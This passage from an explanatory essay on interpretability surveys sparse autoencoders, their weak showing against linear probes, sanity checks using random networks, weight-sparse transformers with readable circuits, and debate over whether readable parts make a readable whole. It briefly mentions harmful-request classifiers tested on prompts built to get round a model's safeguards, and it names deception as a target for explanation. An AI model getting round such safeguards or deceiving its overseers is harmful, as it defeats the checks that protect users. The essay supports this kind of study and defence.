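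The post also shows that ten of the 55 features mattered most. These came from the very start of the network, where the activations still represent single tokens. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6%, and 72.3% for the worst group, while removing only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Much of the repair therefore depended on features that were close to being words, which people could already read.

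In reply, a commenter on the post points out that deleting words works only if someone already suspects that gender is the problem. Reading a list of influential features could reveal a problem nobody had thought of, which is how the Pittsburgh team found the asthma rule. But the same commenter worries that the method may have worked in this case only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, and might fail wherever deletion fails. The post attributes the problem more to the choice of dataset than to the method, and mentions promising results on harder datasets, though still in fairly artificial settings.

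### The same linear model on two sets of variables

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained logistic regression on a language model's activations and, separately, on the autoencoder features that differed most between the yes and no examples, usually 16 or 128. Both models are linear and start from the same activations, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the input variables.

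The researchers expected the features to help most when training data were scarce, unbalanced or full of wrong labels, because using a few meaningful features should make a model less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. For a fair test, they asked whether someone who already had five standard methods would gain by adding the features as another option. In ordinary conditions, the features were the best option on the training data for 14 of the 113 questions, but including them slightly lowered accuracy on new data. Adding them also brought no average gain when data were scarce or unbalanced, and with wrong labels the features did no better than plain logistic regression.

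The features also did worse when the texts changed. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", by itself detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase, so the description was too broad. Another feature identified Italian subjects almost perfectly, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

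The features did help the team notice mistakes in the datasets. In one dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a feature for bad grammar seemed not to match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression on the activations revealed similar errors, but the single feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately. The team later wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising early results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

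Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a more practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. A linear classifier on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards in ways the classifier hadn't been trained on. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the classifier on the activations when tested on new kinds of prompt. A linear classifier trained on the autoencoder's full reconstruction of the activations also did noticeably worse on these prompts, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded some relevant information.

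After these results, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But the autoencoders' features had helped the team spot accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts, and the team still expects autoencoders to be useful for investigating a model's unexplained behaviour.

These results weaken claims about accuracy more than claims about readability. Rewriting the activations as features is a change of variables, so it adds no information. The features would still be useful if they showed people what the model computes, but whether they do is also in doubt.

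### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. They then used a standard test of readability, in which one language model writes a description of a feature and a language model then judges from the description which marked words really activate it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones.

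This makes sense if the features come from the text. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations and passes it on in scrambled form. An autoencoder can recover a feature for a particular word. Such a feature is easy to describe but reveals nothing about what the network learned in training. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, so that it had no consistent pattern, the scores fell almost to chance.

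In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they mostly still responded to only one or a few. The problem may therefore be the average readability score, which scores a feature for a single word as highly as a feature for an idea.

In Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the language model is a trained one but parts of the autoencoder are random. One version keeps the feature directions at random values and trains only the rest. Another fixes the part of the encoder that decides which texts activate each feature. A third lets each direction move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. These are their summary results:

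| Measure | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 (1 is a perfect match) with a direction at right angles to that starting point. This version may therefore learn quite a lot, but finding the right directions hardly improves an autoencoder's scores.

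The same team also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, found 43%. It found 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so the method can work, but real features probably vary a great deal in how common they are.

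### When "blue" and "square" become "blue square"

An autoencoder's features also depend on how many features researchers choose to give it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders with between 768 and 98,304 features on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder must have missed that information. Others made it worse because they repeated information already there.

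Some of the repeated features were combinations. Suppose a network records three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six features, and a blue square activates two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have a value of 1, the penalty for using them separately is 2λ. A single feature pointing between them needs a value of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The penalty meant to uncover the basic features therefore also encourages the autoencoder to merge them.

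Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They conclude that larger autoencoders are unlikely to produce one correct list of basic features, and suggest trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

This is less of a problem for a reader than for the theory, because "Einstein" and "scientist" both have natural meanings, and people also describe the same thing at different levels of detail. But any claim about how many features a model uses, or which ones, depends partly on the autoencoder. Smith and colleagues mention a newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, that seems to have reduced such merging substantially.

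### Training a network with few connections

Autoencoders try to make an existing network readable by changing the variables used to describe it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead changed the network's structure. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Wong and colleagues had applied a similar restriction to the last layer of an image classifier, but here it applies throughout the network.

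Having so few connections also affects the network's features. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while still getting good answers. The remaining part is called a circuit. Its nodes are neurons and similar small parts, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

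The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, a part that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. A positive value leads to a double mark and a negative value to a single one.

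Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, determines whether to close a list of numbers with one bracket or two. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list.

The researchers could use this description to predict when the model would go wrong. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake. Predicting new errors is better evidence of understanding than a plausible description, because random networks can yield plausible descriptions too.

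The researchers chose these circuits partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections in total, and the task uses 9 of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, so that circuit would have been much harder to find without knowing the task in advance.

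Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models have smaller circuits and predict better, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones.

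They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with linear "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, about when a line of code ends in a colon. The researchers describe both results as preliminary.

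### Readable parts and readable wholes

Even if every feature and connection had a clear meaning, people might not understand the model. Wentworth, who argued that labels alone don't make a diagram interpretable, has also argued that interpretability doesn't compose. Wentworth knows how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, how to write a compiler for that processor, and how to program and train a neural network. Wentworth understands all of these pieces and how they connect, but still doesn't understand what happens inside the trained network.

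The argument targets plans to understand a network piece by piece, for example by hiring ten thousand researchers to interpret one small circuit each. As the number of pieces grows, combining the explanations becomes a larger share of the difficulty. Wentworth regards this as the central problem and thinks nobody has solved it.

Supporters of such plans reply that people can choose to combine readable parts in a readable way, as engineers do when they build computers and other enormously complicated systems. They say they never thought readable parts guarantee a readable whole. They see the remaining work as mostly a large engineering project. Others doubt that anybody understands computers and similar systems so well, since people usually have a rough picture of them and few solid guarantees.

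In Wentworth's example, people can trace how transistors give rise to a working program because engineers designed each level so that people working on the next could ignore the details below. They can't extend this explanation through the trained weights, which no engineer designed and which only had to make good predictions. So people can deliberately build systems that are understandable as a whole, but ordinary training gives no reason to expect one.

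Understanding a model also depends on how its parts combine. An additive model mostly sums its graphs, but in a network the effect of one feature can depend on many others, and 73,728 features form about 2.7 billion pairs. The bracket circuit shows that researchers can sometimes predict the behaviour of the whole from its parts, but it covers only one small decision. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour in stronger models to be extremely large, and accept that some of that behaviour may have no simple description.

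The people who defend combining readable parts also concede that equally powerful opaque systems may be much easier to build. The extra compute that weight-sparse models need is consistent with this.

### Both approaches in late 2026

As of late 2026, neither approach has made a leading language model readable as a whole. Sparse autoencoders work on large models and help researchers explore them, particularly by finding suspicious patterns that nobody thought to look for. But a readable description of a feature is weak evidence that the model uses it in its computation. Removing the feature and observing the effect is a better test. Korznikov and colleagues propose their partly random autoencoders as a baseline that new designs should beat.

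Weight-sparse models can be explained in much more detail, but the explanations cover small models and simple tasks. The newest work, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examined single weights in a weight-sparse model trained on code, a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation of their own, far more than in the ordinary ones. These weights are almost as readable as those in a short linear model, although one weight can still take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

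Gao and colleagues suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and looking for the same circuits in stronger models. Alternatively, researchers could use bridges to explain only a narrow part of a leading model's behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests.
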